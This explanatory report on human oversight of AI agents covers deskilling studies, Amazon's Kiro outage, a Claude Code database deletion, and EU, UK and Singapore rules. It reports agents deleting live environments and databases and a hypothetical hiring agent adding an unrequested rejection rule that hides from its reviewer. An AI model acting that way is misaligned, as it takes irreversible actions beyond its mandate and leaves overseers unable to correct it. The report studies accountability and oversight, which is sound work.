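The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last period were 0.93 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish fall corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval. The Norwegian data are therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but not against a smaller one.

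Both results may be correct. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. In contrast to the first Polish study, another one, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reports that training with such software improved the quality of trainees' later examinations, but it included only six doctors.

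A temporary loss would still matter for overseeing agents, because a person who supervises one every day is in the position of the Polish doctors, not the Norwegian ones. But all these doctors were still examining patients themselves, with some help. None of the studies measured people who had stopped doing a job and only checked an agent's finished work. Such people might lose more skill, since they practise less. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions, but that does not show that they would become worse at finding an agent's mistakes. The slogan from Mitchell and colleagues is a reasonable prediction that nobody has yet tested directly.

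### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that such effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The difference between searching and acting is real, but it does not show that the loss of skill is large. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support.

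Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records would help, but disagree with those who think these will solve the problem, because a tired or unskilled reviewer cannot make good use of them. The display that made people more confident when they were wrong supports this argument.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the most far-reaching objection, that better-behaved AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has built such AI, and that training on human approval cannot produce it if the people giving approval have stopped paying attention. They say less about the more immediate possibility that other software will take over much of the checking. Anthropic's automated check already stops far more of the clearly dangerous commands than people do. If that continues, it will matter less whether a programmer can spot a dangerous command, but a biologist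 will still need to know that one fly cannot represent a group, because somebody has to decide what the software should check for.

### What builders and deployers would have to provide

Passi and Singh want responsibility for oversight to rest partly on builders, who make the agents, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar, along with measures to keep reviewers skilled and alert. Samir Passi is an author of both works and of the interviews with developers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The table applies the main proposals from both works to the fly laboratory.

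| Who | What they would provide | What it could mean for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | A link from each result to the steps behind it | Clicking on the group average shows which flies' data the agent used |
| Builder | Controls on the agent, with guidance on using them | The agent stops if it cannot calculate an average for every fly |
| Builder | Information suited to the task | The plot of leg movements appears before the agent labels any frames |
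| Deployer | Access to records and independent review | An outside scientist can examine the logs of a disputed analysis |
| Deployer | Time, training and authority for reviewers | Ryo can reject a result even if its numbers look right |
| Deployer | Regular practice without AI | Scientists analyse some recordings themselves |

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, and that deployers plant known errors in the agent's work, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. They would remove targets that reward reviewers for volume and would not let people review work if they benefit from its approval. An organisation could also track how long each review takes, but they warn that managers might use such data to judge employees. Judging employees this way can discourage careful work, as Cigna's monthly scorecards for its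 doctors show.

These measures would justify asking more of builders and deployers, but the reviewer would still be accountable. Suppose the laboratory had published the proxy fly result after checking only the final numbers. The scientist in charge would have to explain why she had not checked the method, because she knew how the laboratory normally did the analysis, had access to the logs and did not have to decide within seconds. If the agent had kept no record of which flies it used, its builder would have to explain why, and the scientist could fairly say she could not have found out. If the laboratory's director had expected her to approve thirty analyses a day, the director would have to answer for making a proper review impossible.

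Each of these people can be answerable without making the others less answerable, as Kiener argues, but somebody must be able to question them. The director can question the scientist, and a journal or funder can question the director, but it is harder to find anyone who can question the builder. Passi and Singh advise deployers to demand access to logs and a right to independent assessment before they adopt an agent. A large hospital or bank might get those terms from an AI company, but a laboratory with a dozen staff and an ordinary subscription probably would not. Unless the law gives the laboratory such rights, its scientists will go on answering for decisions they cannot fully reconstruct.

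## Amazon's Kiro outage and the dispute over who was at fault

The scientists at the fly laboratory found the agent's shortcut before anyone relied on it, but an agent that works on a live system can do damage before anyone checks its work. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers were using. The agent reportedly deleted the environment the system ran in. Amazon attributes the outage to an engineer's access rights, while a senior employee pointed to the decision to let the agent work without intervention.

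### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said that Kiro had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire, a technology news site, compared the newspaper's account with Amazon's reply.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

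| Point | Financial Times's sources | Amazon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was interrupted | A system used by AWS customers | Cost Explorer in one region | Agreed |
| Use of Kiro | Engineers let it make changes | AI tools were involved by coincidence | Agreed |
| Deletion of the environment | Kiro chose it | No comment in the rebuttal | Unconfirmed |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" | No figure from Amazon |
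| Cause | An agent left to fix a problem alone | An engineer's excessive permissions | Disputed |
| Second incident | AI tools had disrupted AWS twice | It happened elsewhere in Amazon | Location disputed |

The reported deletion matters most for judging the engineer, but the claim comes from anonymous sources. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it. Amazon disputed other parts of the report, so its silence on the deletion is weak evidence that the sources were right.

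Amazon disputes that a second incident affected AWS, but not that it happened. The company called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place in another part of Amazon. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* links one of the two incidents to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools.

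### How the human check disappeared

The engineer using Kiro could have stopped the deletion, and so could a colleague. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks its user for authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure which actions it can take. Kiro's changes also normally need approval from two people, according to Gizmodo, but in this case the company treated the agent as an extension of the engineer. It had the engineer's permissions and could make the change without that approval.

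Amazon says the engineer was using a role, or set of permissions, that was broader than expected. That could explain why nobody else had to approve the change, but not what happened to Kiro's own request for authorisation, because a person's access rights are set separately from whether an agent asks before acting. Either the engineer had told Kiro to proceed without asking, or Kiro asked and the engineer said yes.

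Amazon has not said which, but the senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention" suggests the first. If so, the engineer may have learned of the deletion only when Cost Explorer stopped working.

Inherited permissions are risky even when everyone follows the rules. A company gives an experienced employee broad permissions because it trusts her judgement. Suppose the finance manager can pay up to £50,000 without a second signature because she has done the job well for twelve years. If the invoice agent logs in as her, it can do the same, although nobody has decided to trust its judgement as much as hers. The bank's records would show any such payment as hers.

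### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, and that tighter permissions would have stopped both the engineer and the agent. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally should not be able to run commands on live systems. Ordinary software can also do more damage than the agent did. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software, disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo.

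But permissions determine only what an operator can do. How often something goes wrong also depends on what the operator chooses:

*harmful deletions = number of repair jobs × share in which the operator chooses a harmful deletion × share of those that nothing stops*

Suppose there are 10,000 repair jobs a year, and that engineers would choose a harmful deletion in 1 job in 10,000 and an agent in 1 in 1,000. If nothing stops these deletions, the engineers would cause one outage a year and the agent would cause ten. If better permissions stop 90% of them, the engineers would cause one outage every ten years and the agent one a year. Amazon's argument concerns the chance that a harmful deletion goes through. Fixing the permissions lowers that chance in both cases, but the agent would still cause ten times as many outages as the engineers.

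These figures are invented, and the real rates could be equal. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder, but it gave no error rates in its rebuttal.

Even if the error rates were equal, an agent's mistake would be harder to foresee. An engineer who types a delete command knows she is deleting something. A conventional script deletes an environment only if its code contains an instruction to do so, and a colleague can look for that instruction before anyone runs the script. But when an engineer asks an agent to fix a problem, the request may not mention deletion.

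Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, has described this kind of failure as a problem with agents. In an interview with the technology site The Register, summarised in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026), he said that an agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixated on deleting and recreating it, without any malicious instruction. He added that explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked much better than forbidding it. Hembree does not connect the remark to the December outage, but the behaviour closely resembles what the Financial Times's sources described. If Brandwine is right, the agent's behaviour is a separate fault that engineers can work on, and Amazon's claim to The Stack that this was "not an AI autonomy issue" is too simple.

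### Who could have foreseen it

Amazon's phrase "user error" could refer to a mistake by the engineer who used Kiro or by whoever gave the engineer's role too many permissions. Amazon has not said whether they were the same person or who expected the permissions to be narrower.

The engineer could have foreseen that an agent might choose a bad repair, though probably not which one. Keeping Kiro's authorisation requests on would have been a sensible precaution. But if the engineer believed that a colleague would have to approve any serious change, letting the agent work unsupervised was much less reckless than it looks in hindsight. An engineer who knew the role allowed such changes without approval would be more to blame.

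Whoever set the permissions could have listed what the role allowed and asked whether its holder needed to be able to delete a live environment without a second approval. They did not need to predict what Kiro would do, because the answer is the same for a tired engineer, a faulty script or an agent. Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the outage therefore makes this person's responsibility clearer.

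Amazon could see more than either of them. It built Kiro, decided how the agent's permissions would work, and closely tracked progress towards its goal of having 80% of its developers use AI coding tools every week. That goal didn't tell engineers to leave an agent unsupervised on a live system, but when thousands of engineers use agents under pressure to deliver, some will supervise them badly. In a survey of 1,100 developers cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project's shared history. SonarSource, the company behind the survey, sells software that checks code, so it benefits from such findings. Still, a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

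Amazon risked putting the engineer in the moral crumple zone that Elish describes when it attributed the outage to a user. However, Amazon did not name the engineer in its rebuttal, and it also announced changes to the system.

Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Alexey Grigorev, a freelance developer, was using Claude Code to update a website when it deleted the live site, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation unable to distinguish real systems from ones that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it make and carry out the changes.

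Like Amazon, he blamed the setup and the user rather than the agent. His explanation is more convincing than Amazon's because he had chosen the tool, configured the laptop and decided how much to supervise. At Amazon, different people may have made those choices, so establishing that a human made a mistake does not establish which person should answer for it.

### Peer review and the March outages

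After the December outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents.

The timing of the review also matters. A colleague who approves an agent's access before it starts work is approving steps that nobody has chosen yet. If she instead reviews the proposed change, she can see that it would delete the environment. She may still miss this, as most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command, but she could fairly be asked why she approved the change.

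A second dispute began in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports that customers saw incorrect delivery times on 2 March, which led to 120,000 lost orders. It also reports that Amazon's AI tool Q was partly responsible. A second outage, on 5 March, followed a change that someone deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval process, and led to 6.3 million lost orders.

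The larger loss supports part of Amazon's argument, since skipping a review can be disastrous whether a person or an AI wrote the change. The 5 March outage led to more than 50 times as many lost orders, and the documents, as NDTV describes them, do not attribute it to AI.

An internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). If the reference was accurate, deleting it made it harder for attendees to ask about AI. But the deletion may have been a correction, since Amazon says only one of the incidents discussed involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

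In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer made the final decision, whereas in the reported account of the December outage no person did. The engineer could have refused the advice but may not have known that its source was out of date. It is reasonable to ask both why the engineer didn't check and why the tool used an old page. Amazon accepted some fault, saying that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

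The reports also conflict about the new rules. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this and says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, under which two people had to review each change. NDTV's account and Amazon's could both be true if the two-person rule applied to every change to those systems, with or without AI.

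Such a rule would avoid arguments about whether AI had "assisted" a change, but it would need many reviewers. NDTV reports that engineers were already producing more code with AI, which had strained the usual review process. Two hurried reviewers may each assume that the other has checked the change carefully.

### Ownership without approval

By June 2026, Brandwine was arguing against relying on routine human approval, because reviewers soon stop paying close attention. He prefers "accountability end to end", in which a person remains responsible for an agent's work even if nobody approves each step. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so logs distinguish between an agent acting on a person's behalf and the person acting directly. Amazon also uses narrow permissions and automated safeguards.

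Hembree notes that Amazon sells agents and would gain if customers stopped requiring a person to approve every action. Brandwine's argument still fits the evidence on approval fatigue, and it can be compatible with Amazon's new peer review if colleagues review only a few important changes.

Giving an agent a separate identity addresses the problem of inherited permissions, because the company can grant the agent fewer permissions than its owner has. It also makes the owner easier to find after an accident. Brandwine says he is responsible if his agent writes a script that causes an outage. But it would be unfair to blame him entirely if someone else had given the agent excessive permissions without telling him.

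Kiro's own team has described a safer arrangement for a similar job. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) explains how an agent investigates alarms from the team's live systems. The agent can read the team's AWS accounts but not change them. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis, its evidence and a recommended action in less than 14 minutes. The engineer on call read these and decided what to do.

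About 97% of the agent's actions only read information, so the team could restrict the rest without losing much of the benefit. The engineer still can't predict when an alarm will go off, but she knows she will receive a diagnosis with links to the evidence and have to choose the next step. A confident diagnosis could mislead her at three in the morning, but an agent with read-only access cannot delete an environment. This is one team's account of its own product, and the post gives no overall rate of wrong diagnoses.

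Amazon has also changed how it talks about using AI. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that in May 2026 the company dropped Kirorank, an unofficial internal leaderboard of AI use, after employees had reportedly run agents on meaningless tasks to raise their rank. In October, Terkowitz (2026) told engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that measures such as AI adoption were "deeply flawed" and that results mattered more. Terkowitz called it "a finding, not a failing" when an engineer's work does not benefit from AI, and said the engineer should document the reason and tell a manager.

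The memo attributes the change to rising costs and unnecessary complexity, and does not present it as a response to the outages. The memo could still make it fairer to hold an engineer responsible for choosing to use an agent, because it gives her written support for refusing. How much that support helps will depend on her manager. The memo also tells engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible, and Osmonbekov reports that it encourages managers to find out why their lightest users of AI use it so little.

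## What the EU and Singapore require of human overseers

Amazon could decide for itself how closely its engineers had to supervise an agent. An employer in the European Union that uses an agent to choose between job applicants will have less freedom from December 2027, when the relevant parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, start to apply. Singapore's government has published voluntary guidance specifically about agents.

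Suppose a company with offices in the EU and Singapore receives 900 applications for customer service jobs. It tells an AI agent to find 40 people to interview and asks a recruiter to oversee the agent. On Monday, the agent ranks the applicants by experience. On Wednesday, it still has too many good candidates, so it adds its own rule, rejecting everyone with an employment gap of more than a year. This removes 130 people, many of whom had been ill or at home with children. On Friday, the recruiter receives 40 names with scores, and a button that approves the list and sends rejection emails to the other 860 applicants. She knew she would have to approve a shortlist, but she didn't know about the rule on employment gaps, and her screen doesn't show it.

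### Who has duties under the AI Act

The AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, human involvement does not affect this classification because it does not change what a system is for, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice.

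The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also treat linked agents as one system if their combined work serves a high-risk purpose. The company therefore could not avoid the rules by having one agent read the CVs and another rank them. The guidelines are not binding and leave the authoritative interpretation of the Act to the EU's Court of Justice.

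The Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do. The provider has to make that possible, because Article 16 requires providers to comply with the section that contains Article 14, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* explains. Article 26 lists the deployer's duties. But an employer that uses a general-purpose office agent to screen job applicants can become a provider under Article 25. This could easily happen by accident, since a manager can give an agent a new purpose by typing a sentence.

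Neither article applies yet. They were due to apply to recruitment systems on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The five abilities in Article 14

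The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. A provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

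Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A new rule about career gaps is unexpected performance, but the recruiter cannot detect it from a screen with 40 names and scores. The provider could fix this by showing how many applicants each rule removed. The recruiter would probably notice the number 130 beside the words "career gap". But Article 14 does not require the agent to ask her before it adds a rule.

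She must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because people can know about the bias and still have it. The people in the flight simulator missed failures despite a warning. Having the recruiter judge a few applicants before she sees their scores would probably help more than an on-screen warning, which a provider might add to try to comply.

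Interpreting the output correctly is harder when the agent changes its own steps. A score of 82 could mean an applicant meets 82% of the job's requirements or ranks above 82% of the other applicants. If the agent revises its criteria on Wednesday, a score of 82 on Thursday may measure something different from the same score on Monday. An explanation the provider wrote before selling the system would not cover that change.

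Article 14 also requires that she be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. She can only reinstate an applicant if she knows the agent rejected him. She may also have little time to do it, since a good candidate rejected on Friday may accept another job on Monday.

Finally, she must be able to intervene or stop the system "in a safe state". For this agent, that could mean keeping all the applications and sending no more rejections, much as a self-driving car must stop safely if nobody responds to its transition demand. But she would have no reason to press a stop button on Friday afternoon, because the shortlist looks good.

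These abilities closely resemble Passi and Singh's four proposed conditions for effective oversight. They concern what an overseer can do, so a provider might satisfy Article 14 even if the overseer approves every list without reading it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes why this makes compliance hard to check. A checklist is easy to use but may pass oversight that does not work, while experiments with real overseers take far more effort and have to fit the particular setting.

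Article 14 of the Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before a deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It does not require this before a deployer rejects a job applicant.

### The employer's duties in Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't list time, although "support" could reasonably include it. Spending two minutes on each of the 860 rejected applications would take the recruiter almost 29 hours. A company that gave her one afternoon would struggle to argue that it had supported her properly, but the article sets no minimum time.

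The company must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to people's fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. The rule on career gaps could present such a risk because it may put women who have cared for children at a disadvantage, but someone at the company would first have to find out that the rule exists.

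These duties fall on organisations. If the company never trained the recruiter or gave her no authority to reopen the list, she could cite Article 26 to argue that the company was at fault. The article does not specify when she herself would be to blame.

### Agents that change their own steps

The European Commission has published little specifically on AI agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing rules on AI systems and models cover agents, which are not a separate category. It describes the Commission's thinking as "only preliminary" and gives no advice on when an agent should consult its overseer or what should happen when the agent changes its plan.

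The provider must identify the oversight measures before it puts the system on the market, so the problem Matthias described with operating manuals remains. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It recommends that providers start by listing the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

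Such an inventory is feasible for the recruitment agent. Its provider could not have predicted a rule about career gaps, but could have listed "reject an applicant" as an action and worked out who would be affected. Traceability would also help. If the log records when the agent added the rule, why, and which 130 people it removed, the recruiter can check those applications in under four and a half hours. Without that record, she would have to read all 860 to find the pattern.

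### The older rule on automated decisions

Until the new duties apply, the legal value of the recruiter's review depends largely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

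The word "solely" gives a company a reason to add a person who does nothing, as the "sole basis" laws do for American insurers. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automated profiles without influencing the result does not count as human oversight.

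The recruiter has the authority and the competence, but she has no data on the 860 rejected applicants, so her click does little to make those rejections human decisions. Reading only the 130 applications with career gaps would be an excellent way to find the agent's mistake, but the other 730 people would still not get an individual review.

The company might argue that automated rejection was necessary because it had so many applicants. The 2018 guidelines accept that argument for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. The argument is much weaker for 900 applications, which one recruiter could read in less than a week. Even if the argument succeeded, rejected applicants could still ask for a person to review their case.

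In December 2023, the Court of Justice extended the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had calculated the score, and the bank would be unable to.

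Many employers buy scores from recruitment platforms in a similar way. If an employer rejects nearly everyone who scores below 60, the platform may be making the decision, even though the employer's recruiter submits the rejection. An applicant could then demand an explanation from the platform. When the employer runs the agent itself, there is no outside supplier of scores, and the main question is whether the recruiter's review is meaningful.

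Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a system remains high-risk however good its overseer is. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Britain's test for meaningful involvement

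Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). According to Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

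A British employer can therefore let an agent reject applicants on its own more easily than before, but the employer must inform them and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health information, and these could matter if the agent infers from a gap in a CV that the applicant had been ill.

The ICO opened its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), to consultation on 31 March. As the legal publisher Chambers summarises it, the test in recruitment is whether a person is actively and genuinely involved, can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority to change the outcome. Someone who reads an application only after the rejection has gone out fails this test, though she may provide the human intervention that an applicant can request later. The recruiter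 in the example acts before the emails go out and has the authority to stop them, but she fails the test because her involvement isn't genuine for applicants she cannot see.

This test doesn't require a recruiter to know in advance when the agent will call her or what it will ask, so she can be meaningfully involved even if her role is unforeseeable.

The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

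### Singapore's advice on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. It published a new version in May, after more than 60 companies commented, and updated it in June. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

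IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) holds that people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale, so it first recommends limiting what an agent can do. A company should give the agent only the tools and data it needs, have it follow a set procedure where possible, and prefer technical barriers to written instructions. The company in the example could fix the permitted grounds for rejection, so that the agent could not add its rule on career gaps. It could also withhold access to the email system, so that the agent could not reject anyone by itself.

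One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might set such limits. Dayos, which automates business software, rated each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. By these criteria, an agent should not reject job applicants alone, because a rejection can do serious harm and is hard to reverse.

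IMDA also wants companies to divide responsibility before they use an agent. Senior leaders decide what it may be used for, product teams design and test it, security teams protect it, and users oversee it within those limits. Under this division, the product team would have to explain why the agent could invent a ground for rejection, and the leaders would have to explain why they allowed it to screen applicants. The recruiter would have to explain only how she reviewed what she received.

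The company should then choose which actions need human approval. IMDA suggests high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and would let users add their own limits. Choosing these in advance makes much of the reviewer's role foreseeable again. She can predict that the agent will always ask before it rejects anyone, though not when it will do something unusual. Requests should be short and make the risk clear. She should be able to edit a complicated plan, not just accept or refuse it. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

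Another case study comes from X0PA, which sells AI recruitment agents. The company keeps people in charge of the shortlist and the final choice, explains the agent's scores, and trains recruiters to expect mistakes about unusual career paths. That training might have led the recruiter to ask about career gaps. However, X0PA's account of its own product gives no figures on how often recruiters disagree with the agent. Approving a shortlist also protects rejected applicants only if the recruiter can see them.

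### Checking whether approval works

IMDA recommends auditing reviewers by tracking how often they override the agent, how quickly they respond, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from the others'. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act don't set out checks this specific. A very short response time can suggest that a reviewer isn't examining the case, as it did at Cigna, but an override rate is harder to interpret.

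Suppose 5% of the agent's 860 rejections, or 43, are wrong. A careful recruiter who reinstates exactly those 43 people has the same 5% override rate as a careless one who reinstates 43 at random, of whom only about two were wrongly rejected. To tell the two recruiters apart, the company would need cases where it already knows the right answer, such as old applications from people who became excellent employees.

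IMDA's advice on managing changes also only partly suits this agent. IMDA recommends a review after a model update, a change to the agent's tools or anomalous behaviour. An update is easy to recognise because an engineer installs it. But when the agent adds a filter, nobody has changed the software, so a review would depend on a monitoring system treating the filter as an anomaly.

The table applies the AI Act's two articles and IMDA's advice to the company.

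| Question for the company | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Must it comply? | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | No |
| Who should oversee the agent? | People with competence, training, authority and support | Trained people with expertise in the subject |
| Which actions need approval? | No list for recruitment | High-stakes, irreversible and unusual ones |
| May the agent add a ground for rejection? | No specific rule, but the overseer must be able to detect unexpected performance | Preferably not, if a set procedure can prevent it |
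| How long should a review take? | No minimum | No minimum, but track response times |
| How can it tell whether reviews work? | No specific test of the reviewer | Audit override rates, response times and outliers |
| When is the recruiter to blame? | No rule | No rule |

The last row matters most to the recruiter. IMDA writes that organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee those agents all remain accountable, but it does not explain what would excuse an overseer. A company could follow all this advice and still discipline the recruiter for approving a list whose main defect she could not have seen.

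### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the software, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. He finds that all of them depend on people to judge an algorithm's advice reliably, which the evidence suggests they cannot do. People defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they are often wrong.

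Green's second objection is that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe, so a government agency can adopt software it should have rejected. When the software causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a chance to review and approve those justifications.

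Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in seven, which strongly supports Green's first objection. The Swedish radiologists are a counterexample, because they often disagreed with their software. But the hospitals learned that their arrangement worked by running a large trial, which is the kind of evidence Green wants. His findings are better understood as a reason to test oversight than as proof that it always fails.

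The objection about legitimacy applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR than to the AI Act. Article 22 gives a company a reason to claim that a person was involved in a decision, because human involvement can exempt the decision from the article. The AI Act offers no such exemption, and oversight is only one of its requirements. Article 14 of the Act refers to risks that persist despite the other requirements, which cover matters such as data quality, accuracy and record-keeping. Under these rules, a provider cannot make up for a bad recruitment agent by adding a recruiter. But providers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance before sale, so an outsider may not discover a bad agent until it has rejected people.

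Other critics share Green's concern about false reassurance. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes the complaint that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

### Johan Laux's reply

Johan Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts much of the evidence but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that institutions should expect overseers to fail and limit the damage, as democracies do with politicians. He finds that the AI Act addresses overseers' competence but gives little guidance on making oversight effective. Even a well-trained overseer can have bad incentives. For example, a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling jobs quickly has a reason to approve the list.

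Laux distinguishes between oversight that forms part of a decision and oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. If a rejection is valid only once the recruiter makes it, she needs enough time and information to judge each applicant. If the agent decides and she corrects its mistakes, she needs a good way to find the wrong decisions among hundreds of correct ones. Companies often say they have the first kind of oversight but staff for the second, as this company did when it gave her one button for 860 people.

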